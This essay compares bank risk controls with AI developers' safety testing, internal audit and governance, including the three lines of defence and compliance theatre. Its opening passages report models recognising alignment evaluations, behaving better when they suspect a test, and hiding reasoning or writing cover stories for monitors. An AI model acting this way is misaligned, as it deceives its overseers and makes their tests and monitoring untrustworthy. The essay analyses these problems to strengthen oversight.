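Unlike a bank's portfolio, an AI model may recognise when it is being tested for safety and behave better than it otherwise would. Schuett (2023) treated this as a future possibility in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that, in one test, a version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Mills' sources said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" for the people monitoring them.

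Passing a safety test is weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose one model in ten would behave dangerously in real use. Safe models always pass a certain test, and dangerous ones pass it 20% of the time. A model that passes has about a 2% chance of being dangerous. If dangerous models can recognise the test and pass it 90% of the time, that chance is about 9%, so the developer learns almost nothing from a pass. A failure would still be strong evidence of danger.

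Developers can't assume that a model that behaves well when it suspects a test will behave equally well in ordinary work. It might, if the suspicion doesn't change its behaviour or if it has the same suspicion during ordinary work. Tests can also miss problems for other reasons. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that had gone through OpenAI's existing tests but failed in new ways when staff began using it. The company paused access and used the failures to design better tests.

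OpenAI became more careful because it distrusted its tests, while distrust at the banks made them less careful. The JPMorgan manager who called a loss estimate "garbage" and the Credit Suisse staff who doubted their exposure figures thought the numbers were too high, and their banks kept the positions. AI safety staff mainly worry that a good test result understates the risk, which is a reason to restrict a model until they have other evidence.

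The same distrust could also be used to justify ignoring failures. If a model misbehaves in an artificial scenario, its developer can argue that the behaviour was only a response to an obvious test. A developer that dismisses failures for this reason but accepts passes is applying its doubts selectively, as JPMorgan's Chief Investment Office did. This is tempting because, as Schuett points out, the people who build a model often also test it during training, and they have strong incentives to release it quickly. One safeguard would be for the company to decide before each test how it will respond to a pass, a failure or an unclear result.

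### Borrowing the three lines of defence

Schuett's 2022 article adapts banks' three lines of defence to AI developers. Research and product managers would form the first line, risk management and legal teams the second, and internal auditors who report to the board the third. Schuett advises companies not to make their technical safety and ethics teams the second line. Keeping them out of it would separate research on how to control AI from the job of telling a manager that a particular release is too risky.

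The three lines model is popular, but there is little evidence that it works. In a 2021 survey of chief auditors in Austria, Germany and Switzerland, 96% of those at financial institutions said they used it. Schuett found no high-quality study of whether it reduces risk. Critics say it can create a false sense of security, since people may assume that another line is dealing with a problem. Société Générale's accountants made that mistake when they trusted another team's check of Kerviel's trades.

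The 2023 article focuses on internal audit, which the leading AI developers did not seem to have. Schuett argued that because pausing a model is so expensive, staff have strong incentives to find its safeguards adequate and may follow their safety framework only superficially. Auditors could attend meetings, interview staff and read documents to check for this. They could also take reports from whistleblowers, because they would be independent of management but still trusted with confidential information. Schuett acknowledged that managers often find informal ways to influence auditors and that few people understand both auditing and advanced AI.

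Gomez and colleagues compared what such auditors might examine.

| What auditors examine | How quickly the findings go out of date | Cost | Delay to releases |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model's abilities and safeguards | Quickly | High | High |
| Security, monitoring and response to incidents | At a medium pace | Medium | Medium |
| Who decides, oversees and escalates | Slowly | Low | Low |

Companies will most readily accept an audit of who makes decisions, because it is cheap and delays nothing. It is also the most likely to become theatre, since auditors could confirm that every committee had met without checking whether any committee had changed a decision. An audit of monitoring could have been more useful at OpenAI in June 2026. The company later admitted that the monitors meant to read its models' reasoning had not been running on the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack.

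The EU's code of practice for AI developers requires companies that sign it to make someone responsible for checking their risk management and to report the results to the board. The companies decide who does the checking. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues found little evidence that any outside check covered a developer's governance or its compliance with its own safety framework.

Even good auditors can't make a bank fix the problems they report. Lehman's auditors warned about illiquid investments in 2007, and Credit Suisse's identified the dangers of fixed margins after the loss on Malachite, but neither bank acted in time.

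### Where the comparison fails

Banks can check VaR against each day's profit or loss and learn within months if it is much too low. AI developers have no similar check for catastrophes. Ruling out a 1% annual chance of a catastrophe with 95% confidence would take about 300 years without one. Accidents like the one at Hugging Face provide some evidence about smaller failures, but developers have to set their thresholds largely by judgement and forecasts. That makes it harder to show that a threshold is too loose.

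Some possible harms, such as those from a stolen model, are also irreversible. That makes soft limits even harder to justify than for a bank's largest exposures.

It is also harder to tell whether an AI developer has reduced its risk than whether a bank has. A bank that sells shares can no longer lose money on them, but an AI company may still use a model that it withholds from customers. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising* (2026) describes Model 2, an unreleased system that Anthropic had no plans to sell but used heavily for coding and producing data. Anthropic told Mills that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe". Outsiders looking for compliance theatre therefore need to know what a model can access and do inside the company, as well as whether it is on sale.

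Other differences favour AI developers. Many of their safety staff took the job because they fear what AI could do. One researcher quoted by Fortune (2026) said that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". At Lehman, by contrast, the chief executive was surprised by the losses a stress test showed. Ignorance and habit are therefore less convincing explanations for risk-taking at AI developers. The same researcher said companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors, and even very worried people can accept that as a reason to continue.

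AI developers also publish far more about their tests than banks do about their internal limits. Anthropic, for example, disclosed Model 2 in a public risk report. But test results don't show how a company reached its decisions, and OpenAI has not said which models its safety committee delayed.

### Too much risk or empty controls

On 18 November 2026 a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of AI, called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the company's decision in February to drop its promise to pause regardless of what its rivals did. More than 1,000 people signed within a week, including safety researchers and people who want AI to develop faster.

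The statement mainly accuses Anthropic of taking too much risk, which is a different charge from compliance theatre. A bank can enforce a limit strictly and still set it far too high. Coxon, for example, resigned over the danger but, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*, did not believe Anthropic was currently cutting corners on safety. He feared that competition would eventually push even a careful company to accept greater risks.

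Outside ratings don't settle either charge. The Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, gave Anthropic a C+ in its summer 2026 safety index, the highest overall grade it gave any company, and gave OpenAI a C. Both received a D+ for their efforts to prevent an existential catastrophe. The index includes policies, governance and disclosures, and a company can improve some of these without changing how it builds or releases models.

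Axios reported in August that Anthropic saw no need to pause work on its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page risk report. That is reassuring only if staff can insist on the safeguards when following them is expensive.

OpenAI's critics have asked for evidence that would help answer this question. In September, the Not For Private Gain campaign called on the company to disclose when its safety committee had delayed or halted a model, what the committee knew before the Hugging Face attack, and how many staff it has. The campaign welcomed the two delays Kolter had described, but without their dates and the reasons for them, outsiders can't tell how much the delays reduced risk.
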